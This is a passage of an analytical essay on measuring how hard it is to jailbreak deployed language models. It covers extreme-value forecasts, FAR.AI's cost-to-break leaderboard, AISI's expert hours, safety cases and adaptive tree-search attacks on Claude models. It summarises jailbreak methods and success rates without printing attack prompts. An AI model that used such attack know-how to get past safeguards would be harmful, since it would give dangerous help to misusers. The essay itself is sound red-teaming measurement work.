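Jones and colleagues extrapolate to a larger number of different prompts, rather than to more attempts at the same prompts. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a particular harmful output, even when it is one in a million, and use these estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

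Let Q(n) be the probability exceeded by one prompt in n. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often falls as a power of n. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10^(−6) and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). Then −log Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set.

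The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

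The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny because each was for one exact harmful sentence. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to a real jailbreak test. The researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 75% of cases the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

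*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme-value theory to make a related forecast, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above some limit. If a share G of all prompts has a failure rate at or below the limit, this chance is 1 − G^n, the same formula as for repeated attempts but with n counting prompts. G is hard to estimate because the sample may contain no prompts above the limit.

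Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method of Jones and colleagues using real user prompts marked as toxic and a milder failure, a response that begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had mostly found overestimates, so a tester can't rely on the method to overestimate the risk.

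Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. Chance variation in the highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true relationship is a curve instead of a line, the error can go either way. The most serious error occurs when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kinds and the forecast is too low. They tested this problem with a set in which 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a sample of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. An engineer would say that the test and the forecast involve different failure mechanisms.

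To fix this, they train the model until its worst failures fall close to the line. In the constructed test, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs large sets of scored prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may get lower scores without becoming safer.

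### Repeating an attack and inventing another

All these forecasts assume that future attempts or prompts come from the same source as the ones in the test. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks that adapt to the model's answers. *Escaping Alignment* also explicitly excludes attacks that improve step by step, and Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who don't adapt.

The power law can be used to predict the effect of a new attack. Suppose a new method makes every remaining request 100 times as likely to break on each attempt. As long as the chance of breaking on each attempt stays small, 100 attempts with the new method have the same effect as 10,000 with the old one. In the example with b = 0.3, the share of requests unbroken after 100 attempts drops from 10% to 2.5%. Engineers would call 100 the new method's acceleration factor.

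But testers can't learn that factor, or when somebody will find the new method, from any number of attempts with the old one. The capacitor engineers could calculate their factor in advance because the same chemistry operates at 50 °C and 145 °C. A new jailbreak may also make some requests far easier and leave others as hard as before, in which case no single factor describes its effect.

A forecast for repeated attempts is still useful if testers state which attack, requests and model version it applies to. They can check it before relying on it, for instance by fitting the curve to the first 100 attempts and comparing its prediction with the actual result at 1,000. If the two agree, a forecast for 10,000 is reasonable. A forecast for a billion is much less reasonable, because it depends on requests where the attack succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000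 attempts per request, which is too few to measure rates that low.

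## What it has cost to break deployed models

Two organisations have published how much effort they needed to break current commercial models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures effort in dollars, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it in hours of expert time. Both found large differences between models. For the best-defended models, though, the dollar figures look much more reassuring than the hours.

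### FAR.AI's search

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in two rounds that ended in mid-July 2026. They assembled 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker put together another 500. Nobody changed an attack after seeing a model's answers.

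The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each domain. Running every combination on every request would have taken over two million conversations, so the testers worked in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from a domain unless it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 different requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tried the combinations that still remained on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted any that worked on at least 75% of them as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

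| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $58 as the price of an attack that works in every domain, but the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

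The two lower prices are averages, calculated as total spending divided by the number of finds. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on the random search against Grok, which had 63 finds, and about $5,000 on Gemini, which had 18. These counts are small enough for chance to affect the averages noticeably. If the spending is held fixed, the 95% intervals run from about $46 to $74 per find for Grok and from about $180 to $440 for Gemini.

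In a check against 600 human labels, the automated graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real successes, including a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of successes on every attack, even a perfect biological jailbreak would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% bar. The graders probably miss successes mostly on weaker attacks, since 77% of the expert combinations cleared the bar against Grok in some domain, and an older model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the zeros in biology are weaker evidence than those in cyber, where the graders missed 11% of successes.

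### The cost formula

An average over 63 jailbreaks doesn't quite describe an attacker, who needs only one but has to make sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also model someone who tests combinations in random order and stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak. The expected cost is a product of four numbers:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

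The price per attempt comes from the length of the messages and the developer's charges. Suppose it is two cents.

In the model, the attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests. If at least four attempts succeed, the attacker makes 95 more. The total of 103 is enough to give an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time. If one candidate in ten passes the first screen, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, which cost 35 cents.

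Each candidate then gets a weight between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that it would pass both the screen and the confirmation. Before calculating the chance of passing the confirmation, the model adjusts the candidate's measured success rate, counting anything at or below 50% as zero and anything above 90% as fully reliable. A candidate that works on 80% of requests gets a weight of about 0.96. The number of candidates an attacker should expect to try is the total number of candidates divided by the sum of their weights. If 1,000 candidates have weights that add up to 20, the attacker needs about 50 candidates, at a total cost of $17.50.

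The last factor raises the price when the successful jailbreaks resemble each other. The overlap between two combinations is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding techniques that every combination contains. If n jailbreaks are equally good and each pair has overlap ρ, the factor is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the same expression that corrects for correlated answers to one prompt. Twenty jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.1 give a factor of 2.9, so the final cost is about $51.

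Timm and colleagues argue that a cluster of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number of scattered ones. That is true for an attacker who explores from one promising attack to the next, but the attacker in their model tries combinations in random order, so the average number of tries needed doesn't depend on how similar the successes are. If all 1,000 candidates worked and overlapped by 0.1, the first try would succeed, but the formula would give the cost of about 101 tries. The result is therefore better read as a score that penalises repetition than as an expected cost.

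By this formula, a universal jailbreak of Grok costs between $102 (chemical) and $206 (cyber) in the four domains where the search found any, and one of Gemini costs between $307 (chemical) and $581 (cyber). The launch post uses the simple average, which makes cyber Grok's cheapest domain, at $24. Both are reasonable ways of counting the same experiment, but they give different weakest domains. The redundancy factor may explain the reversal, if many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks were variations on one idea.

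### The bound when nothing turns up

For Claude and GPT, the weights add up to almost nothing, so the formula would give an infinite estimate. Timm and colleagues replace the sum with 3.0, using the rule of three. Because none of the 1,000 combinations they tried worked, they can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 do, so each success takes at least 334 candidates on average. Like any censored observation, this result is only a lower limit.

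At a rate of three in 1,000, about 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations would still work. The limit also applies to the average attacker. At that rate, about one attacker in four would find a universal jailbreak within the first 100 candidates, for less than a third of the average cost.

The $14,200 bound looks too high for an attacker who screens. When hardly any candidates pass the screen, most should take 8 attempts instead of 103. But Timm and colleagues give the same bound with or without screening, and for every model and domain without a find, although the formula starts from each model's own price per attempt. The bound seems to include all 103 attempts for nearly every candidate. With 8 attempts each, the same calculation gives about $1,100.

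That is still more than the highest estimate for Gemini, so the order of the models doesn't change. But the bound drops from 87 times Grok's median cost across the five domains ($164) to about seven times.

### A stable order and an unstable price

Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost model one at a time. The table shows the median cost across domains.

| Setting | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
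|---|---|---|
| Default: 8 screening attempts, half must succeed | $164 | $393 |
| No screening | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 screening attempts | $122 | $285 |
| 30 screening attempts | $323 | $979 |
| 8 attempts, 10% must succeed | $313 | $901 |
| 8 attempts, 70% must succeed | $120 | $325 |

Grok cost less to break than Gemini in every row, and Claude and GPT cost more than either at every setting. The cost varied about eightfold for Grok and twelvefold for Gemini, and it would vary more if the attacker wanted a different degree of certainty. Over the range Timm and colleagues tried, the confirmation test needed from 21 to 441 attempts, and the cost rose roughly in proportion.

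FAR.AI labels safeguards as weak if they cost less than $500 to break, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. Gemini's safeguards are weak at the default setting but moderate if the attacker skips the screen or makes 20 screening attempts. A regulator who used these labels in a rule would therefore also have to specify whether the attacker screens and with how many attempts.

In the sensitivity analysis, the estimated cost falls when the testers raise the bar for a universal jailbreak, although a measure of strength should rise. This is partly because a higher bar takes fewer attempts to confirm. The formula gives 142 attempts at a bar of 60% but only 25 at 90%. A jailbreak that works on nearly everything is surely harder to find than one that works on most things, but in this model the saving from fewer confirmation attempts outweighs the added difficulty of the search.

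Expert guidance changed the effort needed to break the models much more than any of these settings did. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in some domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker drawing from the random pool would therefore need an average of about 16 tries for Grok and 56 for Gemini, while one drawing from the expert's pool would need about 1.3 and 2.2. Even the ratio between the two models depends on the kind of attack, since Gemini takes about 3.5 times as many tries as Grok with random combinations but only about 1.7 times as many with the expert's.

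The expert attacks worked best on much the same combinations of model and domain as the random ones. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations involving Grok and Gemini by average attack success rate, once for each type of attack. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones.

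This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on who picks from the toolkit. But the expert and the software drew on the same 67 techniques, so a different toolkit might give a different order. In a comparison by He and colleagues, different attacks put GPT-4o and a gpt-oss model in opposite orders.

The testers also didn't escalate from mild attacks to severe ones. The 1,000 combinations aren't ordered by strength, so the dollar figure measures how long a random search takes at one broad level of attack. In engineering terms, that is closer to life under a constant load than to strength. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because of their cost, although *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* attributes most of those two models' remaining failures to such attacks.

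### Hours of expert time

AISI's experts do adapt their attacks, and AISI reports how long the experts take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies of the AISI team, adds two comparisons to the ten-minute and seven-hour breaks described earlier.

| Comparison | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different requests | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
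| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row is the most informative because the model and the team stayed the same. The thirtyfold difference comes from the developer's decision to protect one subject more heavily, so a single number for the whole model would be close to meaningless. AISI also found that open-weight models break about as quickly as the less well-defended closed ones. General ability made little difference. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

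Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric", and simple statistics support him, because each time comes from one successful search. If search times followed an exponential distribution, a single break after seven hours would be compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The times for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 39 or more, nearly the full fortyfold gap, about one time in twenty. Expert search times may well vary less than that, but one search per model is not enough to tell.

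A measured threshold can also depend on which attacks the testers know. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), FAR.AI's test of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports three attacks that took 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. All three worked on nearly every harmful request, and the quickest worked on all of them. Someone had publicly posted the quickest attack for the previous DeepSeek model. Testers who hadn't seen the post might have reported a threshold of 45 or 150 minutes for the same safeguard.

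### Where the hours contradict the dollars

In 2026 AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks of the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation.

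FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert working for six hours would have to charge nearly $2,400 an hour to reach FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200.

Both results can be right. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, and FAR.AI tested the public version. AISI's experts could also learn from each refusal, while FAR.AI's attacks did not change. But AISI expected further work to uncover similar jailbreaks, so the bound, which applies only to the yield of one search method, is probably a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have paid.

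Claude Fable 5 has a similar history. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July after fixing the problem. FAR.AI ran its tests about two weeks later, so its zero describes a model that Anthropic had recently repaired after a jailbreak.

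FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear. In mid-November its launch post still gave the July figures, although OpenAI had by then introduced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI has also tested other models separately. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published in November, reports that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under attack. These figures cover only the two ends of a stress scale, so they can't show how much pressure the safeguard withstands before it fails.

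### From effort to risk

A developer who knows how much effort a jailbreak takes still has to show that this effort is enough to deter misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025 AISI presented *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues. In it, a hypothetical developer has people attack its safeguards, estimates the effort needed to evade them, and uses the estimate to model how much that effort would deter misuse.

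A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation works. It needs four inputs: how many people a year would try to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying, how long a jailbreak takes them, and how much the model's help would raise their chance of carrying out an attack. Suppose 200 people a year would try, and a successful jailbreak would raise each person's chance by half a percentage point. If nobody gave up before succeeding, the model would add one attack a year.

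Suppose also that half of these people give up within five hours. The developer then has to assume how long the rest keep trying. In one version, half of those remaining give up in every further five hours. In the other, a few people are very persistent, and the share still trying after t hours is 5/(5 + t).

| Time a jailbreak takes | Added attacks a year, steady drop-out | Added attacks a year, a few very persistent people |
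|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 7 hours | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 70 hours | 0.00006 | 0.07 |

Going from ten minutes to seven hours multiplies the effort by about 40 but cuts the risk by less than a factor of three, because many of these people would willingly spend a working day on the problem. The two versions nearly agree at seven hours but differ by a factor of about 1,000 at 70 hours. The 70-hour row matters because AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. An attack test can't show which version is right, because it measures how much effort it takes to break the safeguard, not how long criminals would keep trying.

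The usefulness of the model's help also needs separate evidence. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answers may be wrong. A break that produces wrong instructions could count fully towards the threshold while adding little danger.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is probably that every attacker has to do all the work of finding a jailbreak. People share jailbreaks, as the 15-minute break of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. If someone published the 70-hour jailbreak and the developer took four weeks to fix it, almost everyone who tried in that time would get through, which would add about 0.075 attacks to the year. With steady drop-out, that is more than 1,000 times the risk from everybody who would have found the jailbreak alone. Clymer and colleagues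 have the developer keep updating the risk estimate after release, but the safety case would still use the 70-hour figure until the developer learned that the jailbreak was public.

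## Attackers who learn and safeguards that change

The most serious objection to treating a breaking threshold as a property of a safeguard is that testing a safeguard differs from stressing a physical component. An oven at 250 °C heats every part of a capacitor, so the weakest part fails without anyone having to find it, whereas an attack tests only the weaknesses that somebody thinks of trying. Attackers also learn from what fails and tell each other what works, and developers keep repairing the safeguard. The objection would still apply if testers solved every problem of grading, ordering and estimation.

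### The cheapest path

Suppose there are n ways to break a safeguard, and they cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ in hours or dollars. An attacker who can find a set K of these paths will use the cheapest one, so the threshold for that attacker is

T(K) = the lowest cᵢ among the paths in K

Testers try a set S of paths and report T(S). Adding a path to a set can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. If the attacker can find every path that the testers tried, and perhaps some others, T(S) is at least as high as T(K). The test can then overstate the threshold but can't understate it. (Testers with inside knowledge may find paths that an outsider would miss, and for that outsider their figure could be too low.)

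Suppose one path costs $50 and 99 others cost $5,000 each. Testers who try 20 of the 100 at random have an 80% chance of missing the cheap one, in which case they will report a threshold a hundred times too high. Measuring the 20 paths more precisely wouldn't help. The average cost wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the cheap path lowers the average across all 100 by only 1%.

The formula leaves out the search for the path that takes the fewest resources. An attacker who doesn't know that path also spends resources on paths that fail, as in FAR.AI's cost model. The minimum is closer to what an attacker spends after reading about a jailbreak that someone else found.

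Computer security has long used a similar calculation. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes compromise graphs, which McQueen and colleagues introduced in 2006. Each point in such a graph is a phase of an attack, and each link has an estimated time. Analysts judge a security measure by how much time it adds to the attacker's fastest route. If two routes take five and seven hours, and a new filter triples the first to 15, the attacker can switch to the second, so the filter adds only two hours.

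The same reasoning applies across models. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model could look for another that will help. If several models can give equally useful help, getting it takes only as much effort as breaking the weakest of them.

But a graph can also have a step that every route must go through, and then every route, including the undiscovered ones, takes at least as much effort as that step. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gives a reason to think language models could have such a step. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he said he had worked on robustness for a decade and had mostly expected attackers to keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders have it when the harmful help is detailed and takes many turns, because the attacker has to get the model to understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands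 of tokens without triggering any monitor. A good monitor would make every route harder. But developers still have to attack the monitor to estimate its strength, and those attacks may also miss its weakest point.

### Effort in place of time

For more than thirty years, researchers have tried to measure how much effort from an attacker a computer system can withstand. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether the mathematics of reliability could describe deliberate break-ins. They replaced time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort could include money, working time, the attacker's experience and anything learned beforehand on other systems.

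If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security is R(e) = P(E > e), the chance that it withstands an effort of e. This is 1 − F(s) with effort as the stress scale. (An even closer ancestor of the breaking threshold is T. M. P. Lee's 1989 proposal to describe security by the "level of threat" needed for a break-in, although Littlewood and colleagues thought his analysis was seriously flawed.)

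The simplest model assumes a constant hazard, which may not hold for attackers. They probably try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the hazard as effort grows, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that these two effects may cancel out, leaving the hazard roughly constant. The owner of a system might also see a constant rate if many people attack it one after another and each gives up quickly.

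If the hazard λ is constant and attackers are independent and alike, the chance that a safeguard survives efforts e₁ to eₙ is e^(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ)). This chance depends only on the total effort, so a thousand people who try for an hour each are as dangerous as one person who tries for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this approach very naive. It seems especially doubtful for language models, because a thousand casual attackers would probably try many of the same public jailbreaks, and few would get far enough to invent a new one.

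Attackers' inventiveness is the hardest part to model. An engineer can in principle list every input that a program might receive, but an attacker may think of something that isn't on the list. A new attack may therefore violate the condition that failures in the test and in the forecast have the same mechanism. Littlewood and colleagues didn't think this ruled out a statistical approach, because an unforeseen attack looks to a system's owner much like an unforeseen accident, which reliability engineers routinely deal with. They concluded that someone should run experiments.

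### Students against a computer network

Two of them then helped run an experiment, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993), that invited final-year computer engineering students with ordinary user accounts to attack a working network of 22 workstations and a file server in Sweden. Twenty-two people came to the briefing, and 13 of them sent in at least one report. Over seven weeks they filed 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first few days.

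About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students seemed to know already. Nine students used the most common method, and it worked for all nine. Seven of them then gained control of the whole system.

The researchers had hoped to combine all the attackers' time and resources into a single measure of effort, but they couldn't find a way. They didn't know how to add an hour of someone's work to a night of computing on many machines, or how to count free software that had taken other people months to write. Students using the same method took very different amounts of time, partly because some had to read the manuals first. Some reported planning time, while others reported only their time at the keyboard. The students also disagreed about what counted as a breach.

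The system also changed during the experiment, though not in response to the attacks, and the change made one method significantly harder. Some students lost interest after gaining full control, disappointed that it had been so easy. Most of these problems will also affect comparisons of the expert hours needed to break two language models.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed. Their success rate is considerably higher in the standard phase, when they use known methods, and drops in the innovative phase, when they have to devise new ones. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breaches in the learning phase to luck.

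The times between breaches in the standard phase appeared to follow an exponential distribution, which implies a constant breach rate, so ordinary reliability methods might work there. Jonsson didn't extend this to attacks in general. In *An Integrated Framework for Security and Dependability*, he criticises a security index for assuming that breaches are exponentially distributed, which he says "in general is not true".

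The phases could make a forecast of attackers' success too low or too high, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker's hourly chance of a first break is 1% during ten hours of learning, 10% during the next 20 hours of standard attacks, and 1% after that. Testers who stopped after ten hours would estimate a rate of 1% an hour and forecast that 26% of attackers succeed within 30 hours, but the true share is 89%. If testers instead measured the 10% rate during the standard phase and extended it from hour 30 to hour 100, they would forecast that about one attacker in 14,500 is still unsuccessful at hour 100, but the true share is about one in 18.

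Jonsson and Olovsson present the phases as a hypothesis, and their attackers were students, so the pattern may differ for professionals. The hypothesis still suggests that testers should record when each break came and whether the attacker used a known method, because total hours alone don't separate the phases.

### Adaptive attacks on Claude

The step-by-step attacks on Claude Fable 5 described earlier come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first published in June 2026. The study tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a later round added Fable 5.1. Another language model wrote the attacks without an expert's help. An answer counted as a break only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

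| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive refinement of one prompt | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Each percentage is the number of confirmed breaks divided by the number of attempts. The refinement attack covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so its percentages for the two models aren't directly comparable.

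The worst-case rates were therefore about 5% for Fable 5 and 8.5% for Opus 4.8, both under tree search. (The paper's conclusion still says that 89% of requests were resisted in Opus 4.8's worst case. That figure may be left over from an earlier panel of three judges, in which case the change of judges alone could account for the difference.)

Static attacks alone would have made Fable 5 look much more robust than it did under tree search. The static test tried each request six times using fixed disguises and produced 17 confirmed breaks. Even if each break came from a different request, only 0.2% of requests broke, compared with 5% under tree search. Part of that gap comes from greater effort, since a single tree search can send the model many messages. In 2025, researchers designed attacks for particular published defences and broke most of those defences, including many that had seemed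 almost unbreakable in their developers' own tests.

As mentioned earlier, a large share of tree search's successes come at its first step. This could be because attackers try their best ideas first, or because the easy requests break first.

### Why both results for Fable 5 can be right

A few weeks after Franco first reported these breaks, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI counted only fixed attacks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, while Franco let the attacker write a new message for each request and counted every success. A 5% break rate is far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold, and each break also used a different message.

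The difference is clearest for Opus 4.8. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for that model either, but tree search succeeded on 11.4% of Franco's cybersecurity requests to it, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks. The two studies may have tested different safeguards as well, because Anthropic repaired Fable 5 at the end of June.

Which result matters more depends on what the attacker wants. Someone planning a long project needs an attack that keeps working, but one success is enough for someone with a single dangerous question. The Cognitive Revolution's list of topics for its interview with Gleave includes the possibility that people underrate such targeted jailbreaks.

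Fable 5 broke less often than Opus 4.8 under tree search, and Franco concludes that most of the difference came from Fable 5 refusing to engage. Across the tree-search and persuasion attacks, Fable 5 returned some text in 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 91%. Among the tree-search attempts that got any text, the break rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. For a breaking threshold, however, an empty response counts as the safeguard holding, unless a technical fault caused it. The unadjusted rates therefore better measure how often an attacker gets harmful help, though they don't show how often the model also returns nothing when a request is harmless.

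### The first break and the second

According to the show notes for Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and jailbreaks are comparable to zero-days, software flaws that the developer doesn't yet know about. A zero-day is valuable while it stays secret, so its finder may have reason not to publish it.

Littlewood and colleagues expected some vulnerabilities to allow many more breaches "with little effort" after the first, so breaches would come in clusters. They therefore defined E, the effort to the next breach, only for the first breach through each vulnerability. They also noted that failed attempts can be valuable. An attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords could sell that knowledge to someone else, who would then need less effort.

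If a jailbreak costs c to find and r each time it is used, N uses cost c + Nr in total. If finding it costs $10,000 and each use costs $1, a thousand uses cost an average of $11 each, while someone who got the jailbreak for free pays only $1 per use. A threshold of $10,000 would therefore apply only to the person who found the jailbreak.

Suppose a safeguard has three weaknesses that take an expert 6, 15 and 40 hours to find and exploit, and the testers found only the last two. They would report a threshold of 15 hours.

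| What happens next | Effort a new attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 hours, for an expert who goes straight to the easiest weakness |
| Somebody publishes the 6-hour jailbreak | 10 minutes |
| The developer blocks it | 15 hours |
| A new model version opens a 3-hour path | 3 hours |

The testers' figure was correct only in the third row, even though they may have measured both paths perfectly. A laboratory should therefore report the effort needed to find a jailbreak separately from the effort needed to reuse it.

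### Repairs and expiry dates

A developer who patches a model changes what the testers measured, just as engineers would treat a capacitor with a new part as a different unit. The patch may be narrow. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording, while the underlying technique might still work. After a narrow patch, the next successful attack may take only slightly more effort than the one the patch blocked.

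A new model version can make many attack paths easier or harder at once. Grok 4.5 removed the universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains. In Franco's study, one-shot persuasion worked about 18 times as often on the newer Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

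Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which could explain part of the rise. One argument against this is that the two versions broke equally often under tree search once unanswered attempts were excluded, but the paper's own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. The improvement on child safety is better evidence that the model itself changed, because a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. Franco considers the direction of the overall change reliable but its size uncertain.

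Account bans make each attempt more expensive without changing the model. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 attempts and the developer closes each account after 50. The attacker needs 20 accounts, which cost $100 at $5 each. Gleave considers bans currently weak because resellers make new accounts cheap, and he suggests a minimum deposit. With a non-refundable deposit of $100 per account, the same attack would cost $2,000. If the developer exempts the testers' account from bans, the test omits this cost and may make the whole service look weaker than it is.

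Fast repairs may also discourage attackers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the defender chooses a strategy first and the attacker responds. In the model, faster repair shortens each compromise, which makes attacks less worthwhile and so also reduces the chance of a compromise. In one comparison, two solutions had the same 58% chance of compromise, but the expected time spent compromised was 0.25 units under one and 0.58 under the other. A threshold doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how hard the first break is, not how long the weakness stays open.

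A threshold therefore needs a test date, a model version and an expiry. It should expire immediately after events such as a new version, a change to the filters or the publication of a jailbreak that takes less effort than the threshold. A laboratory could also set a time limit to account for unannounced discoveries. Suppose attackers find an attack that takes less effort once every four months on average, at a constant rate. The chance that a threshold is still correct is then about 78% after one month and 47% after three, and the laboratory would have to repeat the test about every 27 days to keep that chance above 80%. A developer could estimate the real interval from its own records of reported jailbreaks.

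### What a conditional threshold can support

The best reply to the objection is that engineers' reliability figures are conditional too. Littlewood and colleagues point out that no system has a single reliability, because the figure always depends on how people use the system. A security figure could likewise give the average effort needed to breach a system in a stated threat environment. For example, a laboratory might report that in December 2026, half of the expert teams that knew the public jailbreaks and had 40 hours each broke a certain model version within 12 hours. That statement could be true and useful even if a cleverer team would have needed only one hour.

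Such a figure helps compare models when the attackers, budgets and dates match. If similar teams need 12 hours to break one model and one hour to break another, a buyer worried about attackers like them has good reason to prefer the first. The order could reverse for other attackers, who might find a way to break the first model in half an hour.

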